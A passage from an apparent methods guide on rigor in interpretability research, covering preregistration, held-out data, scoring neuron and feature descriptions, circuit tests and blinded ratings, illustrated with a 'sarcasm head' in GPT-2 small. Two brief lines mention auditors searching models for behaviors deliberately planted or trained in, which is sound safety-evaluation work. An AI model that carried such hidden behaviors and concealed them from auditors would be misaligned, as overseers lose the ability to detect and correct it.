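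A harder objection is that some explanations may be impossible to tell apart, as discussed in the comparison with psychology. If two explanations predict the same result for every input and every intervention that anyone can perform, no experiment can distinguish them. The paper can still claim what they have in common, for example that head 4 in layer 8 carries information about the event to the end of the sentence.

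Researchers should conclude that rival explanations are indistinguishable only after looking for a test that separates them. The matrix and coset accounts seemed to explain much of the same evidence until Wu and colleagues examined the individual weights and tried a different group. Researchers studying the sarcasm head should likewise try "Oh no, another meeting" before they call its rival explanations indistinguishable.

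## Writing down predictions before the confirming test

Suppose the researcher runs the "Oh no, another meeting" test and gets an average effect of 0.30. An effect of 0.75 would have favored the sarcasm explanation and 0.05 would have counted heavily against it, but nobody said beforehand what to conclude from 0.30. Someone who likes the explanation can call it partial support, and a skeptic can call it a failure. Preregistration settles such questions before anyone knows the result. The researcher writes down the prediction, the test and the result that would count as failure, files the document somewhere that records the date, and then runs the test.

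### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro offers a template for studies of how AI agents behave. Researchers who use it give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the rules for excluding responses. They say which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. If they intend to test several models or wordings, they list them all in advance and report them all afterwards. The plan may include decisions that depend on early results, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90 percent, if the researchers write the rule first.

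An interpretability plan also has to name the layers, token positions and components. If the study uses a feature or direction, the plan needs the recipe for finding it, because a "sarcasm direction" computed from other sentences is a different direction. A short plan for the sarcasm head could look like this:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Background | The hypothesis came from patching all 144 heads on 50 sentence pairs. Earlier work tried three token positions and two scores. |
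| Model | GPT-2 small, with a checksum that identifies the weights file |
| Prediction | Patching the head's activation from "Oh no, another meeting. I feel so" into "Oh great, another meeting. I feel so" makes the next word more cheerful. |
| Prompts | 200 new pairs of this kind, five from each of 40 templates. Two colleagues who don't know the earlier results write them after the plan is public. |
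| Data split | The original 50 pairs served to find the head. Only the new pairs count in the test. |
| Location | Head 4 in layer 8, last token |
| Recipe | Copy the head's whole activation. There is no direction to compute. |
| Score | Preference for "tired" over "excited" in the normal run, minus the same preference in the patched run, averaged within templates and then across them |
| Pass bar | Pass: an average of at least 0.40, half the original effect, with a 95 percent interval entirely above 0.20. Fail: an average below 0.20. Anything else is inconclusive. |
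| Control | Patch the other 11 heads in layer 8 in the same way. To pass, head 4 must have the largest effect. |
| Exclusions | Drop a pair if the unpatched model prefers "excited" on the sarcastic sentence. If more than 60 pairs drop out, give no verdict. |
| Stopping rule | Run the test once on all 200 pairs, and add none afterwards. |

Under this plan, an effect of 0.30 is inconclusive, and the researcher has already agreed to report it that way. If the researcher had predicted only "a positive effect", an effect of 0.02 could have counted as a success.

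### What registration changed in psychology

Some journals go further and publish registered reports, which they accept or reject based on the plan, before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

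The 96 percent is hard to believe on its own. Even if all the hypotheses were true, studies with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect would confirm only 80 percent of them. But the 52-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because researchers chose the format, and those who did may have been testing riskier ideas or repeating findings they doubted. The format also combines several changes: reviewers criticize the method early, researchers fix the analysis in advance, and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues say only that the gap is plausibly due in part to less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both.

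*Preregistration in practice*, another comparison of psychology papers, describes two studies that combined registered reports with ordinary preregistered papers and found smaller gaps. In the first, 64 percent of preregistered papers had positive results, compared with 79 percent of the others. In the second, the figures were 48 and 66 percent. The first study also found a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. Registration may have reduced exaggeration, but the difference could also arise if the two groups of papers studied different questions. In the doctoral thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) observes that there has been relatively little evidence on whether registered reports work as intended.

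An interpretability researcher who posts a plan online commits to an analysis but gets no promise of publication, so the 44 percent figure is a poor guide to what preregistration alone would do in this field.

### A retracted paper on rigor

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new psychology findings had replicated at a rate of 86 percent, and credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found a replication rate of 49 percent for older papers. The journal retracted the 2023 paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the researchers had not preregistered their main claim, although the paper said they had. The notice also listed "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the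 data".

The investigation began with a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer. In the published version, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they say that the project originally set out to test whether merely studying a phenomenon affects it, not to measure replicability. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they also objected that an observational study could not show that the practices had caused the high rate.

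Jessica (2024), one of the investigation's reviewers, adds in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the paper also claimed its pilot studies were preregistered, but that a search found only a handful of preregistrations. According to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a week after the critics first asked, the authors could not say whether their analyses matched any registered plan. The post suggests that the authors' reputations may have made the journal's reviewers less inclined to look for a registered plan.

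This case shows that a claim of preregistration can pass peer review without anyone comparing the paper with the plan, though a single case doesn't show that preregistration fails. Smaller departures from plans are common, and the Institute for Replication's check of *Psychological Science* found that authors often failed to disclose them. Readers of an interpretability paper need a link to the plan and a list of differences from it.

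### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have discussed preregistration for several years but seldom adopted it. Organizers held a workshop on it at a computer vision conference in 2019, then at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe such efforts as small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences, and note that AI venues do not require preregistration.

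In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed peer-reviewed preregistration for natural language processing and wrote questionnaires for different types of paper. They hoped preregistration would separate confirmatory from exploratory work, discourage researchers from forming hypotheses after seeing the results and presenting them as predictions, make negative results easier to publish, and reduce the rush to publish first.

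*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favors preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart argues that negative results are scarce partly because they are harder to establish, since a researcher needs only one setting to show that a technique can help but would have to try every setting to show that it never does. Zeny concedes that registration won't make this easier, but says that reviewers would at least judge the study before knowing its results. Socart also expects researchers to register ideas to claim them, which would move the race to be first to an earlier stage.

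The sarcasm study avoids part of Socart's first problem because its plan makes a claim about only one head in one model. A failure on 200 varied pairs is therefore useful evidence about that head, though it doesn't show much about whether some other head detects sarcasm.

### Predicting which model would resist steering

Researchers in two 2026 interpretability studies committed to predictions before running the confirming test. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest correctly. One such error led a model to answer 323 instead of 83. The team wanted to find where in the network the sign is decided and whether intervening there can change it.

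They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the "sign direction" and the pass bars, and kept 2,253 for the test. For each of five models they then saved a plan, the test cases and the chosen layers in Git, a system that records dated versions of files. They did this before computing any test result for that model. Each plan contained six predictions, in outline:

1. The model decides the wrong sign in its late layers.
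2. The chosen layers push toward the sign that the model writes.
3. The sign direction separates cases with a minus from cases with a plus.
4. Removing the direction weakens the model's preference for the wrong sign.
5. Interventions on correct answers have the effect stated in the plan.
6. Steering flips wrong signs, while a random direction of the same size does not.

For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the team predicted that the interventions would do almost nothing.

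| Model | Plan saved | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | August 31 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | August 31 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | September 13 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | September 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-14B | September 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction about Phi-4 is the most impressive because a researcher who equates finding a mechanism with controlling it would have predicted the opposite. By the team's measure, Phi-4's sign decisions were the most clearly confined to late layers, so such a researcher would have expected steering to work well. The plan predicted that steering would flip at most 10 percent of the errors, and it flipped 6 of 145 (4.1 percent). The same method flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs when Llama solved integrals. Hase and colleagues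 had found a similar gap between locating facts and editing them, but Agarwal and colleagues predicted the result for a particular model in advance. They had seen the first 1,000 cases when they set the 10 percent limit, so the test shows that a pattern held on new problems, not that a theory predicted the pattern before they had seen any data.

The total of 23 out of 29 is less informative. Some predictions were easy to meet. For three models, the second prediction required only an average push above zero. Predictions with the same number were also tested differently across models. Prediction 4 involved disabling several layers together in Gemma, but removing the direction from one layer at a time in Llama. The team added Llama's steering test after saving the plan and labeled it exploratory, yet counted it as confirmed. Without it, the score is 22 out of 28.

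According to the appendix, the plan for Gemma specified layers 55 and 58, and the team scored those layers even though the test data then favored layers 58 and 60. But the main text says layers 58 and 60 were fixed beforehand. If the appendix is right, someone who reads only the main text will mistake a choice informed by the test data for a prediction. The saved plan did not prevent this discrepancy, but outsiders can check both accounts against it, which they could not do for an ordinary paper.

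### A gate that failed

In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), Xun set conditions for each stage of a patching study. Xun trained a small transformer on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, two quantities, X and Y, tend to move in opposite directions, although raising X raises Y. From a few records of a world, the model had to predict Y after someone set X to a given value. When the records mixed ordinary observations with experiments, the model got the direction of the effect wrong in 19 of 50 worlds, apparently because it copied the correlation.

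To find where this happened, Xun ran the model again with the observations set to zero, then patched activations from that run into the normal one. The score was

R = (patched slope − normal slope) / (zeroed slope − normal slope)

where the slope measures how much the model's prediction for Y rises with X. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it had the full effect of setting the observations to zero. Before collecting data for each stage, Xun fixed a gate, the condition the result had to meet.

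| Stage | Result | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the positions that hold the observations, layer by layer | R of 1.01 to 1.04 in the first four layers, against at most 0.21 for other positions in those layers | Passed |
| Patch the eight most promising components together, on worlds not used to choose them | R of 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from −0.43 to 0.67 | Failed |
| Repeat the first test in two chosen layers of a model trained with another seed | R of 0.98 and 0.94 | Passed |

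Xun reports that the search isolated no small circuit. Without the second gate, Xun might have drawn a diagram of the eight components and called it the circuit. The interval is wide because the test had only eight usable worlds, so a small circuit might still exist. Xun revised the protocol once and disclosed the change, which was made after testing the software and before collecting any of the data that depended on it.

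The paper also has a registry of negative results. In an early set of 10 worlds, the model seemed more likely to ignore the experiments when the misleading correlation was stronger. But in 50 worlds, the correlation was 0.77 where the model got the direction wrong and 0.73 where it got it right, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .14). A researcher who stopped at 10 worlds could have published the pattern as a finding about the mechanism.

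One of Xun's preregistered predictions failed. The model had learned a bias toward positive effects, and Xun predicted that retraining it on effects of both signs would remove this bias on an outside benchmark. The bias fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. Xun now proposes that the bias has two layers and that retraining removed only one. This explanation fits the results, but Xun arrived at it after seeing them, so it needs to be tested with a new prediction. The paper's appendix only summarizes the patching plans and decision logs, so readers can check less than they can in the sign study.

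### Can researchers run the experiment first?

Socart raises the most obvious weakness of preregistration, which is that researchers can explore first and register only what worked. In interpretability this would take minutes, since the model and the prompts are already on the researcher's computer. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to provide a history of their pilot work. A dishonest researcher can lie about it, but lying is riskier than not mentioning the pilot work, especially if colleagues expect to see the raw outputs.

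Zeny proposes registering studies before the data exist. Socart replies that most NLP papers reuse old datasets, so this would allow only one registered study per dataset. The objection is weaker for the sarcasm study because colleagues can write 200 new sentence pairs in a few days. If they write them after the plan is public, the researcher cannot have tested them already. Agarwal and colleagues stored their test cases with the plans, which prevented later substitutions, but the team already had the cases, so readers have to trust that nobody had measured anything on them.

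The date can also be doubtful. Git dates each saved version using the clock on the user's own computer, so the user can backdate it. Publishing the files on a hosting site is better evidence, although the owner can delete a project and upload another. Independent services such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted date the plan themselves, and using one takes little effort. A researcher who prefers Git can also register a copy with one of these services.

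### Is openness enough?

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers don't need to know what a researcher originally planned, and that a well-justified unplanned analysis is better than a poor preregistered one. Readers can judge a result from a clear rationale for the analysis, public data and code, and tests of whether the conclusion holds under reasonable alternative analyses.

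Rubin is right about the last point, and a multiverse analysis can show more about a fragile result than a plan for a single analysis can. But openness helps only with what the researcher releases, and Vaccaro points out that shared code doesn't show the versions that came before the final experiment.

Vaccaro also argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, in reply to Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. But when interpretability experiments are this inexpensive, a skeptic can instead test the claim on fresh prompts. That would often be more convincing than any registered plan, though reviewers working to a deadline rarely do it.

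### Do plans discourage exploration?

Much interpretability research begins without a hypothesis. Socart describes a similar case in NLP, an exploratory study of how a multilingual model applies what it learns in one language to others. The study found patterns nobody could have predicted. If journals reward preregistered work, supervisors may steer students away from such projects.

Some evidence counts against this worry. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a review for neuroscientists, describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But they rated only finished papers, so the ratings don't account for projects that people never started.

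Exploratory work can also be good science. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) dispute the claim that exploratory work implies poor statistical practice. *The torture of straw men*, a reply from an advocate of reform, objects that reformers hold similar views but not exactly that one. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers can explore freely as long as they label the work as exploratory. The sarcasm researcher can look through every head in the model and write the plan only when one seems worth a serious test.

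Socart also fears that a public prediction will make researchers more attached to it and so increase their confirmation bias. The sign study may be an example. Agarwal and colleagues attribute Gemma's four near misses to the choice of layers and say the effect is real. They may be right, but they would have had less to explain if they had made no prediction. The saved bars at least let readers see that the predictions fell short and judge the explanation for themselves.

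Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as legal or medical applications. This is a sensible starting point for interpretability too. A wrong paper about sarcasm in GPT-2 small wastes some researchers' time, and labeling it clearly as exploratory may be enough. But a company that cites a "deception feature" as evidence that a model is safe to release should be able to produce a dated plan listing the results that would have counted against the claim.

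## Testing an interpretation on data that played no part in forming it

A dated plan achieves little if the researcher tests the prediction on the same sentences that suggested it. The original 50 pairs led the researcher to head 4 in layer 8, so they were almost bound to support a claim about that head. Held-out data, which the researcher doesn't use to form, tune or select the interpretation, could contradict it. The significance of a success on held-out data depends on how much those data differ from the original pairs.

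### Splitting the data

Suppose the researcher has 300 new sentence pairs, ten from each of 30 templates. A sensible split would go like this:

1. Divide the pairs before recording any activations.
2. Keep each template in one part. If "Oh great, another meeting" is in the first part and "Oh great, another deadline" is in the last, the second sentence is hardly new. With ordinary text, keep whole documents together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used separate articles for writing descriptions of features and for testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.
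3. Explore freely in the first 15 templates, including the choice of head, position and score.
4. Use the next five templates to check progress, as often as necessary.
5. Run the final test once, on the last ten templates.

If the patch succeeds on 90 of the final 100 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 82 to 95 percent, assuming the pairs are independent. With ten pairs per template and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between results within a template, the 100 pairs are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones, so the interval should be wider. The final pairs also give an estimate of the head's effect that isn't inflated by choosing the head with the largest effect out of 144.

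### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set loses its value once its results influence the interpretation. Suppose a researcher thinks of 21 clues to when a latent activates, such as an exclamation mark or the word "another", and all are useless. The researcher uses each clue to predict whether the latent activates on each of 100 held-out sentences, half of which activate it. Each clue will be right 50 times, give or take 5. If the clues are independent, the best will typically be right about 59 times.

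Combining the clues inflates the score further, even though the researcher uses only the 21 scores and never studies the sentences. If the researcher reverses every clue that scored below 50 and takes a majority vote of all 21, the result will be right on about 64 of the 100 sentences, but on only half of new sentences.

Rewriting a description after each disappointing score fits it to the sentences used for scoring, so each revision needs to be tested on new sentences. A set of prompts can also stop being an independent test when a whole field reuses it. Researchers have tried so many circuit methods on the indirect-object task that a new method's success there may partly reflect choices shaped by earlier results on the task.

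Some statistical methods remain valid when researchers look at the results repeatedly as data come in. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Asiaee on evaluating causal claims in mechanistic interpretability with such methods. For the sarcasm study, asking colleagues for another 100 sentences would be simpler.

### Four kinds of new data

| New data | Example | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
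|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from an old template | "Oh great, another deadline." | The effect was not due to the particular events in the first sentences. | The head may respond to the template. |
| New templates | "Nothing says fun like a tax audit." | The effect holds across wordings of this kind of sentence. | It may depend on short, invented sentences. |
| New domains | Sarcasm in product reviews and film dialogue | The claim covers several kinds of text in GPT-2 small. | Other models may work differently. |
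| New models | A head that the same search finds in another model | The mechanism is not peculiar to one network. | The models may share it only on the prompts tested. |

The rows are in rough order of difficulty, but an interpretation can pass the test in a lower row and still fail one above it. A head might have counterparts in five models and still work only for sentences that begin "Oh great". Researchers should therefore report which prompts they used in each model.

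The researcher also has to choose what to measure on the new data. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small using new content words, names held out from the earlier work, and reworded prompts. Patching head 9 in layer 9 originally recovered 1.02 of the difference between the altered and normal runs, where 1 is full recovery, and recovered 0.96 with reworded prompts. SAE features for particular names kept activating as before, but their effects on the output became much weaker. A test that measured only when the features activate would have missed this weakening. The study covers one task in one small model, and its experiments took about 20 minutes of computing in total.

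Success on new models and datasets can still leave part of a claim untested. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, hallucination detection carried over to both, but this could not show that only the selected neurons would work.

### Predicting activations from a description

To test a description of a latent, researchers usually give it to a judge, often a language model, and see what the judge can predict about new text. There are three common methods:

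- **Detection.** The judge decides which passages activate the latent. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, mixes passages from across the range of activation strengths with 20 random passages that don't activate it.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a version for images. Given the description "green vegetation", for example, the judge predicted the response to new image patches on a scale from 0 to 10.
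- **Writing new inputs.** A person or model writes text that should activate the latent, and the researcher runs it through the network.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a form of the third method that needs no description of the latent. A language model wrote texts that resembled a latent's strongest examples. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to activate on these texts, although human readers confirmed the resemblance. On average, latents in larger dictionaries failed more often.

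Two figures help show where a description goes wrong. Precision is the share of texts matching the description that activate the latent, so a description that is too broad has low precision. Recall is the share of activating texts that match the description, so one that is too narrow has low recall. Suppose the researcher has relabeled the sarcasm latent "complaints" and tests this on 10,000 new sentences:

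| | Complaint | Not a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 450 | 50 |
| Latent silent | 1,350 | 8,150 |

precision = 450 / (450 + 1,350) = 25%

recall = 450 / (450 + 50) = 90%

The description is much too broad. Perhaps the latent responds only to complaints about chores and appointments. A detection test with 50 active sentences and 50 random silent ones would still give the description a high score. A judge who recognizes complaints perfectly would be right about 45 of the active sentences and 43 of the silent ones, for a score of 88 percent. If the researcher replaced the random silent sentences with silent near misses, such as complaints about food and the weather, the judge would get all 50 wrong. The score would fall to 45 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

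*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found this effect in units that respond to every token starting with a certain letter and to some other tokens. On a held-out sample with equal numbers of tokens that did and did not activate the unit, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. Over the whole vocabulary, neither description fitted well, with both F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 0.55 and 0.65.

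Simulation can also favor broad descriptions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" still got a high score.

Researchers have proposed harder tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) asks the judge to distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that activate the features that fire in the most similar places. It also suggests a correction that takes less computation, dividing a description's score by the number of features that share it. In one published set of descriptions, this would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101.

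An easy test can still be useful for comparing two networks. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons averaged 87 percent on tests with ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. That was 43 percent higher than for an ordinary network with the same loss. The comparison is evidence that the new design's neurons are easier to describe, but the 87 percent doesn't show that the descriptions are precise.

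### An early audit of GPT-4's descriptions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a score that only about 0.6 percent of neurons reached.

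The test for each neuron used sentences containing words that matched its description and others containing tokens that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. The neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among the descriptions tested, those with higher original scores did no better.

The original scores missed these errors because they came from ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts will include it about 0.5 percent of the time, so the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

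Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which may be unfair to descriptions written from the strongest examples. A higher cutoff might have raised recall, but it could not have raised precision, because fewer of the matching words would have counted as activating the neuron. Vague wording also made the descriptions hard to test. More than 30 percent of them contained "related to", and it is unclear whether a question mark fits a description such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods".

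They also tested whether the described neurons affected the output. For example, they took neurons' activations from "The year after 2000 is" and substituted them into the model's run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The audit cast serious doubt on those descriptions, but it covers only one old model and one method of writing descriptions.

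### The 2026 neuron descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. A judge then used the descriptions in all three ways.

The 95 percent accuracy in the detection test was against random text, the easiest comparison, and is a poor guide to how well a description would help find examples. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of the passages that activate it and 5 percent of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

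The simulation test was harder because the judge had to predict activations token by token, and the researchers measured whether the predictions could do the neuron's work. When they switched a neuron off, the model's predictions got worse. Substituting simulated activations repaired part of the damage:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

The simulation repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. If 80 percent of the total damage were repairable, for example, that would be about 58 percent of the total. The test also covered only strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise. Within those limits, it is better evidence than the detection score, because a description that covered far too many tokens would probably do harm by adding activation in the wrong places.

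In the third test, the judge wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A mostly wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such texts, but an overly broad one could. For example, someone told that the sarcasm latent responds to "complaints" might happen to write about a dentist's appointment. The test is also easier to pass if the writer can see the activations and try again.

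Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. A random direction mixes the activity of many neurons, and nobody expects it to represent a concept. If random directions had equally simple roles, simplicity would not be a reason to prefer neurons. Description scores need a similar comparison, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores can be as good for untrained networks as for trained ones. An accuracy of 95 percent for neurons would be much more impressive if random directions scored 60 percent than if they scored 90.

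Practical uses provide other hard tests, such as Shone and Dunlap's comparison with trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors in models. Researchers had deliberately trained these behaviors in, so they knew the right answer. testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

### Three tests for a circuit

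A circuit makes a larger claim than a description, because it says which parts of a network carry out a behavior and implies that the rest are unnecessary. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this claim into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. Shi and colleagues allowed the chance to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.
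- **Independence.** After the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's scores. If they still rise and fall together, some of the relevant information is outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should be necessary. To see how much a useless edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove an edge from each. Removing a real edge should change the score more than at least 90 percent of these removals do. The test includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

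They applied the tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: the next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

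The compiled programs, whose circuits are known, passed every test, as they should. The induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. The researchers could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the edges of the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful to the model. But both circuits matched the model better than random circuits 90 percent the size of the whole network, so the original researchers had found something real.

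A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, at least for equivalence and independence, because a circuit passes unless the data show that it fails. Using fewer prompts therefore makes passing easier. If the full model beats the circuit on 8 of 10 prompts, the data can't rule out a true rate of 60 percent, so the circuit passes. At 80 of 100, it would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real difference.

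A researcher could instead require evidence that the rate lies between 40 and 60 percent. Even a circuit that won exactly half the time would then need roughly 70 independent prompts to pass. None of these prompts should have been used to find the circuit, and a pass would apply only to the kind of prompt tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. It also proposes comparisons with other artificial networks, such as partly trained copies of the model, to show whether a finding depends on what the model learned later in training.

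### When one person writes both sets

A held-out test may repeat the researcher's framing. If all 300 pairs follow the same idea of sarcasm as the original 50, a head that responds only to unpleasantness could pass the test on every part of the split.

Such a test can still catch a result that was due to luck. A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass. Sentences written by someone who believes in the sarcasm head are likely to favor it, so if the effect disappears even on those, the researcher has little reason to keep the hypothesis.

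To test the framing, the researcher needs examples from people who don't share it. Colleagues could write sarcastic sentences without seeing the first set or hearing the proposed definition, or the researcher could use sarcastic reviews labeled for another project. Colleagues in the same field may have similar blind spots, and a language model asked for sarcasm may produce the most familiar kind, so several sources are better than one.

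The researcher can find some difficult cases by searching a large collection of text for sentences that strongly activate head 4 in layer 8. People who don't know the hypothesis can then judge which sentences are sarcastic. If most are plain complaints, the researcher will find this out even without having considered complaints as a rival explanation.

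## Hiding the expected answer from the judges

The people who sort head 4's strongest sentences into sarcasm and plain complaints are useful partly because they don't know what the researcher hopes to find. Keeping such information from the people who judge a result is called blinding. It takes little computing, but someone other than the judges has to hold the key. Researchers can hide several things:

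| What to hide | From whom | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which method produced a feature | People rating how clear it is | They favor the method they invented. |
| Whether a unit is real or a control | People naming what its examples share | They find a theme because they expect one. |
| Which hypothesis the researcher favors | People labeling sentences | They count borderline complaints as sarcasm. |
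| The text that activates a feature | A researcher tracing its connections | They pursue only the connections that fit the text. |
| What someone planted in a model | People searching the model for it | They recognize the answer without having to discover it. |

Blinding reduces confirmation bias but doesn't restrict researchers' other choices. A lab could blind its raters perfectly in three studies and still publish only the most favorable one.

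### Early ratings that hid the method

The best-known blinded ratings date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers wanted to know whether new methods produced features that people could interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in a one-layer language model. Adam Jermyn, one of the team, blindly rated 412 activation ranges, weak as well as strong, from 162 features and neurons. He scored his confidence in the explanation, how well the activations and effects on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for feature ranges and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

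Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the study had only one rater, and the blinding may have been imperfect. The team describes one neuron that responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A rater who knew that neurons often behave like this could have guessed which units were neurons.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used more raters and found a much smaller difference. A gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which design each feature came from. They answered whether each feature was interpretable with "yes" (scored 2), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). The researchers compared gated and ordinary features from the same part of the same model, judged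 by the same rater, so a strict rater would lower both scores.

Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than ordinary ones, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = .060). The researchers concluded that gated features were at least comparable, but not definitely better. They also disclosed that, because of a debugging problem, raters saw the features from Gemma's attention layers separately and knew where those came from. Each feature received only one rating, so there is no way to tell whether two raters would have agreed.

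*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) compared SAEs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input instead of reproducing activations. The researchers shuffled together 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, rated them all, and only then checked which kind each one was. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

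They gave no interval for this 6-percentage-point difference. A 95 percent interval would run from about 10 points in the SAE's favor to 22 in the transcoder's, so the result is compatible with a moderate advantage for either. The totals also don't show that sixteen of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features.

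### Newer ratings and a measure of agreement

Some blinded studies from 2026 use AI judges. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two AI judges rated 75 features under code numbers, 25 from each of three dictionary designs. The researchers matched the designs on how often their features were active, because a difference in activity could have affected the scores. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.74. The researchers called one compressed design statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary one, but a sample this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

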